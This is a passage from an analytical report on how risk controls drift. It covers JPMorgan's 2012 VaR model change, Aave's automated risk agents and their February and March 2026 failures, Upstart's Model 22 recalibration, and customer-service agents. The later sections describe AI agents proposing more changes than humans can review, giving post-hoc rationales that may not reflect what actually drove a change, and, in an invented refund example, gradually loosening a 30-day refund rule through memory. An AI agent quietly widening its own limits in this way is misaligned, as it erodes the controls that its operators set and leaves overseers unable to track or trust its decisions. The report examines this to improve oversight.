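The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main regulator, could also have intervened, because it received reports of the breaches and notice of the new model. According to Mother Jones, the regulator's officials told the Senate hearing that they had concentrated on parts of the bank they considered riskier, and one agreed that the new measure should have been a warning sign. The board had less opportunity to intervene because the CIO's managers did not report the problems to it.

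There were at least five chances to stop the change. The people involved each relied on a check that someone else was supposed to have made, and most of them weren't hiding anything from the next person.

### If people drift too, does AI add anything?

A sceptic could conclude from this case that AI adds nothing new, and would be largely right. The traders had a reason to want a lower figure, the reviewers were in a hurry, and the bank changed the measure but not the limit, all without machine learning. The most obvious remedies do not depend on AI either. The bank could have run both models side by side for six months, required the CIO to stay within its limit on both, and stopped the unit that took the risk from hurrying the people who approved the measure. JPMorgan Chase told investors in 2013 that its regulators had ordered many of the same reforms that its own task force and a board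 committee recommended.

The sceptic wrongly treats the amount of drift as fixed. JPMorgan needed months to build one new model and introduced it on a particular date, so anyone could compare the figures before and after. Software can re-estimate a risk model every month without a launch. If each update lowered the reported risk by 5.6%, the figure would halve over a year, the same drop as the CIO's, but anyone comparing one month with the next would see a fall of only 5.6%.

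An AI agent could also propose more model changes than people can review. If a proper review of one change takes an analyst two weeks, a team of four can review about 100 a year. An agent that proposes 20 changes a week would produce 1,040 a year, and the team would have to approve nine-tenths of them unread or grow to forty people. At JPMorgan, separate groups of people had to change the VaR model and the prices, whereas an agent with access to both could change them in the same afternoon.

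A change made by an AI system may also be harder to investigate afterwards. The Senate subcommittee could question bank executives and regulators in public and compare their answers with their emails, although Iksil and other key figures in London declined to be interviewed. A person can usually describe what they knew and what worried them, and can face consequences for lying. A language model will also give reasons for a change if asked, but it generates them in response to the question, and they may not describe what actually produced the change. The supplier may also have replaced the model by then.

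People can also object before the damage occurs. Iksil did, and the analyst who asked for more support did too, in a way, but nobody acted on what they said. Developers can build an agent to raise concerns too, but somebody has to make sure that it does so when those concerns conflict with the growth target, and that the warning reaches a person with the authority to act.

### What software could have done better

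Automation would have prevented some of JPMorgan's mistakes. A system that logged each edit to the VaR formula could have shown when the error appeared and who introduced it. Software could also have recalculated old results after every edit. It could have applied the same pricing rule to every position each day, leaving the traders less freedom to choose favourable prices. For a bank that moves risk data by copy and paste, a well-run automated system is probably an improvement, even with the problems above.

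Consistency does harm when the rule is wrong. The faulty formula was consistent, and a bank that had automated it would have repeated the error more reliably. Complete logs would not have been enough either, since JPMorgan already had a record of more than 330 breaches and its regulator had received reports of them. An AI system could help by listing the worst breaches first, but someone would still have to order the traders to sell.

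Software can also block any trade that would take a unit over its limit. At the CIO, this would have helped considerably with the limits that managers ignored, such as CS01, but much less with VaR. A block at $95 million would have stopped the CIO from adding risk in mid-January, then allowed it to resume as soon as VaR under the new model was $66 million.

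## Aave's automated risk agents in 2026

At Aave, an online lending service, software enforces risk limits and changes many of them without human approval. JPMorgan's traders, by contrast, could stay above a limit for months because no software stopped them. In February 2026, one of Aave's automated changes led to a dispute over whether it had ever had a minimum for one of its interest-rate settings. In March, another change forced the repayment of $26.6 million of healthy loans.

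Aave is a set of smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain. Some customers deposit digital currencies to earn interest and others borrow them. People who hold a token named AAVE, rather than a board, vote on the rules, own a shared treasury and hire outside firms for specialist work. Until April 2026 a risk management company, Chaos Labs, worked out most of the risk settings. LlamaRisk, a non-profit group that Aave partly funds, gave a second opinion, and a third firm, BGD Labs, developed software.

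### Collateral and liquidation

Aave requires borrowers to deposit collateral worth more than their loan instead of checking their income. If the value of the collateral falls too close to the debt, anyone may repay part of the debt and take collateral worth the amount they repaid plus a bonus. This is called liquidation, and it protects the depositors whose money Aave has lent out.

Both episodes involved ether (ETH), the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Owners can earn roughly 3% a year by locking up ether to help run the network. A token named wstETH represents this locked ether, and its exchange rate rises as the yield accumulates. Many customers deposit wstETH, borrow ordinary ether (in a form named WETH), turn it into more wstETH and deposit that too. In the proposal *Automation of the Slope2 Parameter via Risk Oracles*, Chaos Labs estimated that these customers held positions worth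 five to ten times their own money, on margins of 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points, so a small change in price or interest can ruin them.

Suppose a customer has wstETH worth 100 ETH as collateral and owes 93 ETH, and Aave allows liquidation once the debt exceeds 95% of the collateral. If Aave's price for wstETH drops by 2.85%, the collateral is valued at 97.15 ETH. The debt is then 95.7% of the collateral, so the position can be liquidated.

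### How a setting changes without a vote

By November 2025, Aave had let its risk advisers make small changes without a vote for about two years. That month, its token holders approved a new framework for making such changes automatically. Chaos Labs and BGD Labs' *Chaos Risk Agents* (2025) set out the design, and its vote record lists about 687,000 tokens in favour and none against.

Chaos Labs' engine, which runs outside the blockchain, computes a new value and publishes it as a recommendation. The Agent Hub contract checks general conditions, such as whether enough time has passed since the last change. A smaller contract, the "agent" itself, checks that the new value is within a permitted range of the current one and then writes it into Aave. Token holders can change the range or withdraw the agent's permission, but nobody has to approve individual changes to the value.

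The agents have delegated authority, with a cap on the size of each change they make. Most of the limits below come from *AGRS (Risk Stewards) migration to Risk Agents*, which moved existing automation to the new framework. The price cap limits come from the *Risk Agents maintenance proposal*, which took effect in March 2026. Core, Prime and Linea are separate Aave markets. Pendle tokens work somewhat like bonds with a maturity date.

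| Setting | What it controls | Largest single change | Minimum wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply and borrow caps | How much of a currency customers may deposit or borrow | 30% | 3 days |
| Loan terms for Pendle tokens | How much customers may borrow against them, and when liquidation starts | 0.5 points | 3 days |
| Discount rate for Pendle tokens | Their price before maturity | 1 point | 2 days |
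| WETH interest rates on Prime | The cost of borrowing | 0.5 to 5 points, depending on the component | 1 day |
| Slope2 on Core and Linea | Extra interest when a pool runs short | 4 points (lower from March 2026) | 8 hours |
| Price cap: reference rate | The starting point for the highest exchange rate Aave accepts | 3% | 3 days |
| Price cap: growth limit | How fast that highest rate may rise | 10% | 3 days |

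Neither proposal lists a cumulative cap, or a fixed floor or ceiling, for any of these settings.

Chaos Labs' published designs describe formulas and statistical rules, such as a growth limit based on the last 90 days of yields, and document no machine learning. The engine's code is private, so outsiders can't rule out machine learning, but "automated agents" is a safer term than "AI agents". The contracts would process a value from a language model in the same way as one from a formula.

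### An interest-rate setting that fell during a shortage

Aave keeps a shared pool for each currency. If borrowers have taken everything in the pool, depositors can't withdraw. The interest rate therefore rises with utilisation, the share of the pool on loan, and rises much faster above a threshold. For WETH on the Core market in early February, the threshold was 92% and the rate at that point was 2.35%. A setting named slope2 determined how much more borrowers paid beyond it:

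interest rate = 2.35% + slope2 × (utilisation − 92%) ÷ 8%

Slope2 used to be fixed at 20%. Chaos Labs argued that this made rates jump whenever a large depositor left, so that borrowers with thin margins rushed to repay at once. Its agent would start from a lower value, raise slope2 for as long as the shortage lasted and then let it fall back to a floor. Chaos Labs promised upper and lower bounds "enforced mechanically, not heuristically".

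LlamaRisk's *Retro* (2026) compares this design with what happened. By its account, Chaos Labs had set slope2 for WETH at 8% and described each market's starting value as the minimum.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Slope2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February, 07:00 | Utilisation passes the 92% threshold | 8% |
| 6 February, 13:00 | First change, with utilisation at 95.42% | 6.5% |
| 7 February, 03:00 | First increase | 8.36% |
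| 7 February, 11:00 | Second increase | 9.75% |
| 7 February, 15:00 | Chaos Labs moves the threshold to 94% | 9.75% |
| 12 February, 05:00 | Slope2 drops below 8% again | under 8% |
| 13 February, 11:00 | Last of the cuts | 6.73% |
| 15 February, 02:00 | Utilisation peaks at 99.85% | 6.73% |
| 16 February, 10:00 | Next increase | 9.15% |

After the cut on 6 February, borrowers paid 5.13%. They would have paid 5.77% with slope2 at 8%, and about 10.9% with it at the old 20%. Most of the difference from the old rate therefore came from the published move from 20% to 8%, and little from the disputed cut. But the cut, made six hours into a shortage, went in the opposite direction to the design.

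On 7 February, staff at Chaos Labs raised the threshold by hand under their own delegated powers. Utilisation was 93.82%, which was above the old threshold but below the new one, so the pool was no longer over the threshold even though nobody had repaid a loan. JPMorgan's new model had ended a breach in much the same way.

The worse shortage came a week later, late on 14 February, when one customer withdrew about 69,000 WETH ($139 million) and almost nothing remained in the pool. Slope2 stayed at 6.73% for 43 hours after utilisation passed the new threshold. LlamaRisk counts 125 consecutive hours below 8% in this second period, although the start and end times it gives are only 101 hours apart.

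### Floor or starting value?

LlamaRisk alleged that the agent had gone below its published floor of 8%. Chaos Labs replied that 8% had only ever been a starting calibration, which it could change like any other value, and that the cut to 6.5% was deliberate. Yields on staked ether were falling and the queue to stake more was long, so in its view higher rates could have triggered the disorderly repayments that the agent was meant to prevent. It attributed the long periods without changes partly to a rule that skips very small updates.

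The results partly support Chaos Labs. Starting on 2 February, depositors withdrew more than 600,000 ETH, while borrowers' debt fell by only about 340,000 ETH, and the shortage left no unpaid loans. But on 16 February, Chaos Labs (2026) recommended that another Aave market raise slope2 for WETH from 8% to 14%, to approximate what the agent would do there. Conditions in the two markets may have differed, but Chaos Labs was evidently open to higher rates in at least one of them.

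LlamaRisk has the better case on the wording. Most people who read that slope2 decays towards a floor, and that software enforces the bounds, would expect the floor to be enforced. However, the limits listed for the contracts covered only the size and timing of a change. A cut from 8% to 6.5% is 1.5 points, well within the 4 points allowed. If there was a floor, it was in Chaos Labs' private software, where Chaos Labs could change it.

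Outsiders could see every value of slope2 on the blockchain, but not the growth rate, the decay rate, the minimum or any manual override. They therefore couldn't tell from the public record whether the cut from 8% to 6.5% came from a programming error, a minimum set lower than the published one or an employee's decision. Chaos Labs' explanation didn't clearly distinguish between these causes. The company compared the cut to the judgment calls its staff had always made, but attributed the slow response a week later to a policy "derived by our algorithm".

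Chaos Labs promised to give timely updates on parameters and algorithm changes in future. A participant in Aave's forum welcomed the promise but said it did not replace an account of what had already happened. The participant asked for a short report with a timeline, the exact internal values and the cause of each departure from the design.

### The price cap on 10 March

Aave values wstETH by multiplying its exchange rate by the price of ether. An attacker who managed to inflate the exchange rate could borrow against value that did not exist. Aave therefore calculates a cap and uses whichever is lower, the live exchange rate or the cap. The formula, in *Dynamic Calibration of CAPO Parameters via Risk Oracles* (2025), amounts to this:

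cap = reference rate × (1 + yearly growth limit × years since the reference date)

The reference rate should be the true exchange rate on the reference date. If the two don't belong together, the cap is wrong.

By March 2026 nobody had updated the wstETH reference of 1.1572 for over a year. The growth limit had been 9.68% a year in July 2025, about three times the real growth, so the cap had risen far above the true exchange rate, leaving an attacker a lot of room to inflate the rate. Chaos Labs' new agent was supposed to fix this. The vote authorising it took effect on the morning of 10 March, and the agent sent its first update about two hours later, at 11:46 UTC.

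According to Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2026), the engine had calculated a new reference of 1.2282, the exchange rate seven days earlier. That was 6.1% above the old value of 1.1572, but the contract allowed a rise of only 3%, so the reference went up to 1.1919. The date had no such limit and moved to 3 March as planned.

But the exchange rate on 3 March was higher than 1.1919. At the usual growth of 0.06% to 0.08% a week, it had last been that low about nine to twelve months earlier, so the formula added seven days of growth when it should have added most of a year's. The table uses the 9.68% growth limit to show the effect. The true exchange rate at the time was about 1.229.

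| | Reference rate | Reference date | Resulting cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.1572 | More than a year old | At least 1.269 |
| The update as intended | 1.2282 | 3 March | About 1.230 |
| The update as applied | 1.1919 | 3 March | About 1.194 |

Because the cap was now below the true rate, Aave used the cap and undervalued wstETH by about 2.85%.

The cap fell below the true rate because of the 3% limit and the new date together. The limit was meant to keep a bad value from moving the price too far, but here it let through only part of a correct change. Without the limit, the intended values would have worked. With the limit and a suitably older date, the cap would have stayed well above the true rate. Even rejecting the oversized change outright would have been better, since the old cap was too loose but did no harm that day.

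Chaos Labs thought a 3% limit was plenty. In the discussion of its *Post-Mortem*, it explained that wstETH needs far less than that in a normal week and that the same limit had to suit assets that grow faster. The calculation assumed that somebody refreshed the reference regularly, but nobody had done so.

### Two minutes of liquidations

The first liquidations happened in the same block as the update (a block is a batch of transactions, which Ethereum processes about every twelve seconds). LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026) reports 47 liquidations within about two minutes, and the *Post-Mortem* puts the total at 10,938 wstETH across 34 accounts. LlamaRisk checked every affected customer's position as it stood one block earlier and found that none had been open to liquidation.

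The liquidators acted as they normally would. A liquidator who repaid 10 ETH of debt could take collateral worth 10.1 ETH at Aave's price, including the 1% bonus. At the true price, that collateral was worth about 10.4 ETH. Liquidators gained roughly 499 ETH in total, of which 382 ETH came from the wrong price and the rest from bonuses. LlamaRisk put the borrowers' loss at $1.03 million.

LlamaRisk noticed the liquidations within minutes. Chaos Labs confirmed at 13:13 that it had paused the agent's updates and at 14:11 that it had found the cause. The corrected price took effect just before 15:54, more than four hours after the error. Almost all the harm occurred before anyone could have read an alert, though the response may have been decent by industry standards.

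TokenLogic, another of Aave's contractors, proposed in *wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* (2026) that Aave pay the borrowers 513.19 ETH, including 1 ETH for goodwill. Refunds from the blockchain's transaction market and Aave's own liquidation fees covered about 155 ETH, and one of the traders who had profited later returned 41.62 ETH. That left the treasury with a net cost of 316.94 ETH, about $650,000 at the price on the day of the error. One forum member supported the payment but objected that contractors have little reason to test carefully if the treasury always covers their mistakes. He wanted the firm responsible to pay the money back.

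Chaos Labs at first said that the incident did not reflect a design flaw in the cap or in its own engine. In its reply to the *Post-Mortem*, LlamaRisk traced the cause to the engine, which had produced values that didn't fit a fixed and publicly known limit. Chaos Labs then accepted responsibility as the operator, but still described the case as a narrow one caused by an unusually old reference. LlamaRisk's account is more convincing, because the agent was switched on because of old references and its first update was always likely to meet one.

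### How far the limits would let the reference move

The 3% limit was too tight for one correct update, but it is very loose over a year. An agent that raised the reference rate by the full 3% every three days could make 121 changes in a year and multiply the rate by about 36 (1.03¹²¹), with every step within the rules.

The July 2025 proposal would have allowed a 5% change every 14 days, or 26 changes a year, for a total rise of about 3.6-fold. The version that went live allowed ten times as much movement over a year, despite its smaller step, because the wait between changes was shorter.

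A 36-fold rise in the reference would switch off the protection, but it wouldn't by itself raise any price, because Aave uses the lower of the cap and the live rate. Someone would still have to inflate the live rate to profit. Chaos Labs' design also requires the engine to read the reference from the asset's own contract, so the reference should never exceed a real past exchange rate. This would be a much better bound than 3% if software on the blockchain enforced it. On 10 March the contracts accepted 1.1919 as the rate for a day when it had been 1.2282, so they evidently didn't check the submitted rate against the actual one.

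Chaos Labs had advertised an earlier version of this system by promising that its constraints ensured "only accurate and appropriate changes". A limit on the size of a change can't ensure that the change is accurate. It can reduce the harm from a wrong change, but only if a smaller change does less damage, and on 10 March the smaller change did more damage than a larger one would have.

### The case for automatic changes

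Slow changes also carry risk. The preliminary vote on the agents took three days and a binding vote still had to follow, while a single transaction can empty a WETH pool. Delays matter even for the price cap, where hours are less important. Chaos Labs calculated in July 2025 that the old reference would let an attacker inflate wstETH by as much as 9% before the cap took hold, and that monthly updates would reduce this to about 0.7%. LlamaRisk supported the proposal for monthly updates and agreed that old references would make an attack more damaging.

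According to the people running it, the system had a good record before 2026. Chaos Labs' *Supply and Borrow Cap Risk Oracle Constraint Specification* (2025) reported 140 updates in a few months across three markets with $3.5 billion of deposits. After the March incident, Chaos Labs referred to thousands of parameter updates without incident, and Live Bitcoin News' *Aave fixes stETH oracle bug that triggered 700k in liquidations* attributed a figure of 3,000 parameters to Aave's founder, Stani Kulechov.

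The clean record is only partly reassuring. Even if all 3,000 changes had been alike and independent, it would still be consistent with a failure rate of one in a thousand. The changes also weren't alike, since most were to other settings, such as deposit caps, and the failure came on a new agent's first update. An "incident" in this count also seems to mean visible losses, so the cut to slope2 in February would presumably not qualify.

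### Testing a change before it takes effect

LlamaRisk's main technical remedy was for the operator to test each update on a copy of the blockchain and check the result before sending it. On 10 March, this would have shown a cap of 1.194 against a live rate of 1.229, and comparing the two numbers would have been enough to reveal the problem.

Chaos Labs announced a similar check: its engine would refuse any update that put the cap below the current exchange rate plus a margin for growth. It also planned to calculate a matching date whenever the limit reduced a reference value, and to call in people when reaching the intended value would take too many steps. Both checks would run in its own software, so outsiders would again have to trust that they worked. Chaos Labs was also talking to BGD Labs about adding safeguards that would run on the blockchain.

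Some forum members wanted a circuit breaker that would pause liquidations when a price suddenly dropped. Chaos Labs warned that this could interfere with the cap's purpose. If an attacker inflates the live rate to 1.5, the cap has to stay far below it, and a rule that treats every such gap as an error would help the attacker. This is a fair objection to pausing the cap while it operates, but a weaker one to testing updates in advance, because a refused update leaves the old cap in place.

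LlamaRisk also proposed that, before Aave approves a new agent, somebody should publish an analysis of the most extreme values its limits permit. For the price cap, this would mean pairing a low reference rate with a recent date, which immediately produces the March failure. LlamaRisk had come close to identifying this problem in 2025, when it warned that a growth limit set too low would make Aave undervalue collateral. It expected this to reduce how much customers could borrow, but didn't mention liquidations.

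Tighter per-step caps are a less reliable remedy. Before the interest-rate agent started, LlamaRisk's *Chaos Labs Risk Stewards* comment had questioned whether a limit of 4 points every eight hours would let it respond decisively under stress. The largest step in February was about 2.4 points, so the size limit was not what held the agent back. The March proposal then lowered the limit for WETH to 1.5 points. The lower limit would still have allowed the disputed cut from 8% to 6.5%, but the next morning's rise from 6.5% to 8.36% would have needed two steps at least eight hours apart.

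### A second signature

LlamaRisk also asked for the power to co-sign changes. Manual changes already needed signatures from both Chaos Labs and BGD Labs, but automatic updates needed none. Rekt's *Aave* reports that the Agent Hub executed the March update one block after the engine published it, which left no time for a person to read it.

The number of updates determines whether people can review them. Chaos Labs expected to refresh most price-cap references about once a month, so the 14 assets covered at launch would produce about 170 updates a year, which two people could review properly. The interest-rate agents covered 15 settings after March and could change each one three times a day, for up to 45 changes a day. A human co-signer would soon approve these without reading them, as Anthropic's testers did, and waiting for approval would defeat the purpose of a fast response. For those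 settings, an automatic test written by someone other than the operator is probably the better second check.

LlamaRisk had a stake in this. It was asking for authority held by a rival contractor, and within a month it was preparing to take over that contractor's work on a larger budget. Its technical points about the March failure still hold up, and anyone can check the arithmetic.

### After Chaos Labs left

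Chaos Labs ended its work for Aave in early April. Its stated reasons were a disagreement over how to manage risk and a lack of money, according to yyctrader's *Chaos Labs Terminates Aave Engagement Citing Risk Misalignment and Inadequate Funding* (2026). Chaos Labs' engine has published no updates since 8 April, according to LlamaRisk (2026), and people took over the settings. LlamaRisk recommends changes, and Aave Labs, one of the organisations that develop Aave, reviews them. Both must sign. A forum member asked what would happen if the two disagreed on an urgent change. LlamaRisk's reply explained their roles but gave no procedure for settling a dispute.

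Outdated price-cap references were still a problem. LlamaRisk's *CAPO SnapshotRatio Update Across Aave V3* proposed a vote to refresh them for 21 price caps. Anode, a voting delegate, supported the proposal and noted in its record of decisions, *Anode Delegate Platform*, that some references were more than 800 days old. The worst case was sUSDe, a token that earns a yield on a dollar-like currency. Its cap was 52% above the real exchange rate, so an attacker could have inflated the rate by that much before the cap took effect.

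LlamaRisk plans to bring automation back using software that Aave controls, and to require a second signature on updates. Aave Labs and trusted partners could inspect the code, and a public registry would list the key parameters. Ordinary token holders could then check a published floor against the one in use, though they might still not see the code that computes each new value.

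## Upstart's lending model in 2025

More than 100 banks and credit unions price and approve loans with a machine learning model from Upstart, a US company founded in 2012. Lending through the model can become stricter or looser even if no lender changes its written limits, whereas at Aave anyone could read each new value of a setting on the blockchain. In the summer of 2025 the model raised its estimates of borrowers' risk and approved a smaller share of applicants, and Upstart's fee income fell short. This was recalibration, as in the first section's example of Calder's default model, but here the drift was towards too little risk.

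Upstart says in a securities filing that lenders can specify certain parameters of the loans they are willing to make, and the rating agency KBRA describes the lenders as lending according to their own underwriting standards. Software compares Upstart's estimates with the limits the lenders set.

### From record approvals to a missed forecast

Upstart launched Model 22, a version of its lending model, in early May 2025. On its second-quarter earnings call, Upstart (2025) credited the model with most of the increase in its conversion rate from 19% to 24%. The conversion rate is the number of loans made divided by the number of genuine requests for a loan offer. It differs from an approval rate because some approved applicants turn the offer down.

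In the third quarter the rate fell from 23.9% to 20.6%. According to Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), the model had responded to signs of economic stress in July and August. The company tracks this stress with the Upstart Macro Index, which measures how far economic conditions have pushed defaults above a fixed long-run baseline, so a value of 1.25 means 25% more defaults. The index rose by almost 0.2 during the quarter and then subsided. As a second reason for the fall, Sanjay Datta, the chief financial officer, said the model had charged higher interest rates because borrowers were repaying early, which leaves less interest to cover defaults.

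Applications rose by more than 30% to over 2 million, so Upstart still made 428,056 loans, 15% more than in the second quarter. At that quarter's conversion rate, the same applications would have produced about 69,000 more loans. Management called the model's caution the main cause of the gap, but two other changes contributed. Upstart had started counting applications for home loans, which would have lowered earlier conversion rates by less than half a percentage point, and its new marketing attracted people who were somewhat less likely to qualify (Upstart, 2025).

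| Measure | Earlier expectation | Reported or revised on 4 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue | $280 million (company) | $277 million |
| Third-quarter loans | $3.3 billion (analysts) | $2.9 billion |
| Full-year revenue | $1.055 billion (company) | $1.035 billion |
| Full-year fees | $990 million (company) | $946 million |

Upstart's fees were about 6%, or roughly $16 million, below what it had expected internally, but interest on loans it held itself offset most of the shortfall, so the total revenue miss was small. The shares opened 14.8% lower the next day, according to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025), and closed 9.7% lower.

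### Ten applicants and one unchanged limit

Harbour, an invented credit union, lends to anyone whose expected loss is at most 10% of the loan. Ten people apply in June, when the index is 1.25, and ten others with matching finances apply in August, when it is 1.45. If losses rise in proportion to defaults, each estimated loss is 16% higher in August (1.45 ÷ 1.25 = 1.16).

| Applicant | Expected loss, June | Expected loss, August | Result in August |
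|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 3.5% | Approved |
| B | 4% | 4.6% | Approved |
| C | 5% | 5.8% | Approved |
| D | 6% | 7.0% | Approved |
| E | 7% | 8.1% | Approved |
| F | 8% | 9.3% | Approved |
| G | 9% | 10.4% | Refused (approved in June) |
| H | 10% | 11.6% | Refused (approved in June) |
| I | 11% | 12.8% | Refused |
| J | 12% | 13.9% | Refused |

Harbour made eight loans in June and six in August, and its limit was 10% in both months.

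Whether Harbour's risk appetite changed depends on the economy. If defaults really will be 16% higher, G and H are now too risky for Harbour, and refusing them is what its board asked for. With the model left alone, Harbour would have kept accepting loans with true expected losses of up to 11.6%, which would have been a hidden change in its risk appetite. If the rise in the index was a statistical accident, G and H are as safe as they were in June, and Harbour is now applying a limit of about 8.6% (10% ÷ 1.16) that nobody chose.

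Harbour couldn't tell from its reports which of these had happened. The reported average expected loss on approved loans was 6.5% in June and 6.4% in August. If the rise was an accident, the true August average was 5.5%, but the reports would still show 6.4% because Harbour, like Calder, takes the figure from the model.

An error in the other direction would have made Harbour's reported loss look even better. If the index had wrongly dropped to 1.05, Harbour would have approved nine people and reported an average expected loss of 5.9%, but the true figure would have risen to 7%.

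### Protection or overreaction

Upstart's defence is that the model worked as intended. Dave Girouard, then the chief executive, called its caution "a feature, not a bug" and said "we don't overrule the model". There is a good reason for such a policy. Upstart earns most of its money from fees on loans, while its lenders and investors bear most of the losses. Executives who could overrule the model would, like Calder's head of sales, be under pressure to do so whenever it tightened lending, but under very little when it loosened it.

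On the same call, Girouard said the model was "maybe overreacting", and Paul Gu, then chief technology officer, conceded that in hindsight one could call the result a bit of a false negative. Gu attributed part of the tightening to real changes in repayment and part to sampling error. Upstart has data on many borrowers, but they are a small sample of the US economy, and random variation in who defaults can look like a trend.

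Suppose 5,000 borrowers of one kind have a payment due this month, and 2% of them normally default. That is 100 defaults, but chance alone typically moves the count by about 10 in either direction. An index of 1.3 for this group could therefore easily read 1.17 one month and 1.43 another, with no change in the economy. Halving the error takes four times as much data. Averaging over four months instead of one would provide it, but would make the model slower to respond to a real recession.

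Gu said the company had since cut the measurement error by about half, but he did not explain how. His team did much of the work of measuring the error only during the third quarter. This suggests the model was adjusting to movements in the data before anyone at Upstart had a good measure of how much of the movement was noise. American Banker reported that an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies told clients the company's explanation was confusing and at odds with the wider market.

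The model most likely moved in the right direction but went too far, though Upstart has not published how much of the tightening was noise. It is unclear how deliberate the tightening was. Gu also told analysts that "we were knowingly making a choice with our model" to be more conservative. He may have meant that staff watched the tightening, considered it and let it continue. Or he may have meant only that they had chosen earlier to build a responsive model, in which case perhaps nobody considered and accepted the tightening itself.

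### Who pays for too much caution

Suppose that Harbour's limit of 10% is the point at which interest just covers losses and expenses. If the August estimates were wrong, refusing G cost Harbour a profit of 1% of one loan, and refusing H cost it nothing. If the estimates were right, lending to both would have lost it about 2% of one loan. A lender could therefore sensibly prefer a model that tends to overestimate risk, which supports Girouard's remark that overreacting is better than underreacting. The lost profit would matter more if Harbour had a lot of money waiting to be lent, and in 2025 Upstart's lenders were offering more money than its borrowers could use.

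Upstart loses its fee on both loans, however small the lender's profit would have been. Its shareholders lost more. The shares fell by $4.49 on 5 November, or about $440 million across the 97.3 million shares listed in Upstart's *Form 10-Q* (2025). Some of the fall must reflect the weaker forecast and doubts about the model in general.

Borrowers have the least say. Most people who take personal loans through Upstart use them to refinance other debt. If G owes $6,670 on a credit card at 24% and is refused a loan at 18% to refinance it, G pays about $400 more in interest a year (the rates are invented). Approved borrowers can lose too. The index fell back within months, but rates on personal loans are usually fixed, so a person who borrowed in August may pay a higher rate for years because of that month's caution.

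### The lawsuits

On 7 April 2026 an investor, Anthony Dunn, filed a proposed class action in a California federal court against Upstart and four of its executives. Bloomberg Government's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026) summarises his claim that Model 22 was calibrated too conservatively, which reduced approvals and revenue. According to Faruqi & Faruqi's *UPST INVESTOR DEADLINE APPROACHING* (2026), a notice from a law firm looking for clients, the complaint alleges that the model often overreacted to bad economic news and that Upstart misled investors about the model's accuracy and how realistic the revenue forecast was. The notice presents "overreact[ed]" as an admission and omits Girouard's "maybe".

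These are allegations, and no court is known to have ruled on them. A notice from another law firm, Berger Montague (2026), lists the case as pending and gives investors until 8 June 2026 to apply to lead it.

Investors had also sued in 2022, alleging among other things that Upstart's positive statements were misleading because its conversion rate was already falling. The Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse records that a judge in Ohio dismissed only part of the case and allowed it to proceed as a class action in March 2025. The case was still open that June.

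### How the loans have performed

Business recovered quickly, which fits Girouard's description of the summer as a speed bump. Fourth-quarter revenue was about $296 million, above the $288 million Upstart had forecast in November (Statementdog, *Upstart Holdings Inc (UPST) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, 2026).

In its shareholder letter, Upstart (2026) reported that loans from the eight quarters before the fourth quarter of 2025 returned an average of 7.09 percentage points more than US government bonds, and that each quarter's loans beat the bonds by at least 6.23 points. The average includes loans from the summer of 2025, which were only months old, so their return must be largely a forecast. KBRA left Upstart's last two loan securitisations of 2025 out of one review because they were less than six months old.

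Good returns would not settle the argument, because they come only from people the model approved, and the dispute is about G and H, who never got loans. A lender could test whether it is refusing people who would repay by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and counting how many default. Upstart's published results for the period include no such test. A weaker test would compare defaults on the August loans with the August estimates. If the model was too cautious, it should have predicted more defaults than occurred.

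Later events give the cautious reading some support. Upstart (2026) put the index at 1.53 on 3 November 2026, not far below its 2024 peak of 1.68. On the same day, the company said economic conditions were weighing on its outlook and forecast full-year revenue of about $1.35 billion, down from about $1.4 billion at the start of the year. Many borrowers from the summer of 2025 were presumably still repaying then, so the lenders may be glad of the stricter estimates. But this could be luck, because the model was responding to conditions in July and August 2025, which later eased.

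### Who reviews a recalibration

In a December 2026 release, Upstart (2026) says that it "regularly recalibrates" the model on its latest reading of the economy. According to its shareholder letter, the company updates the model throughout the year and highlights only the major updates. By the end of 2025 it had released Models 24 and 25. The only regular check that Upstart describes in any detail is in its *2025 Access to Credit Report*, which compares a year of the model's decisions with those of a more traditional model. This comparison can show whether Upstart's method approves more people, but not whether a particular recalibration in July was sound.

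The public record does not show who reviewed the changes of July and August 2025, whether that person could have refused them, whether lenders heard about them beforehand, or whether any lender objected. Upstart may well have had a careful internal process. The banks among its lenders have their own duties under US guidance on model risk, which a later section covers, but their checks are not public either.

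Upstart publishes the index, which is more than most lenders offer. Because the baseline is fixed, the index can't drift with recent data as Calder's three-month average did, and anyone following it in August 2025 could have seen the estimates rising. But it covers only the economic part of the model, in simplified form. The monthly rerun of old applications suggested earlier for Calder would capture the whole effect. With it, Harbour would have seen eight approvals become six and could have asked Upstart why in August instead of waiting for the November results.

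It would also have had reason to question the effect of Model 22 in May. The model raised the conversion rate by about five points, more than the 3.3 points by which the rate later fell, and Upstart presented the rise as a gain in accuracy. A more accurate model can approve more people at the same risk, but a model that underestimates risk also approves more people, and the two produce much the same figures in the first few months. Analysts spent much of the November call asking about the later fall in the conversion rate.

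Upstart may face more outside scrutiny. In July 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency conditionally approved its application to open a national bank, as Law360's *Upstart Gets OCC's Conditional Approval For Bank Charter* reports. If the bank opens, federal examiners will be able to ask who signed off each recalibration.

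## Service agents that loosen their own refund and discount rules

A customer-service agent with a memory can change its behaviour between releases, while the underlying model and the written policy stay the same, whereas Upstart's staff know when they release a new version of its lending model. Such agents answer complaints, and some can also grant refunds, discounts or store credit. The conditions for granting these are control standards. For example, a refund may require a fault and a purchase within the last 30 days. Most of the evidence on how agents loosen these conditions comes from simulations, and some comes from one real shop that was little more than an office fridge.

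### From one refund to a rule

Larkfield, an invented online shop, sells headphones and refunds faulty ones within 30 days. Its agent may make exceptions worth up to £50. Customers score each conversation out of 100, and the software records a score of 90 or more as a success.

1. On day 41, a customer reports that an earbud has died just before a long flight. The agent makes an exception and refunds £40, which is within its delegated authority.
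2. The customer gives a score of 98.
3. The agent stores a short record: faulty earbuds, refund, success. It leaves out the date and the fact that this was an exception.
4. A month later, another customer complains about crackling headphones on day 60. The software searches the memory for similar cases and shows the agent the earbud record, along with the past success rate of each possible action.
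5. The agent offers a refund, the customer gives a score of 96, and the memory now holds two successes.

After enough repetitions, the 30-day limit exists only on Larkfield's website.

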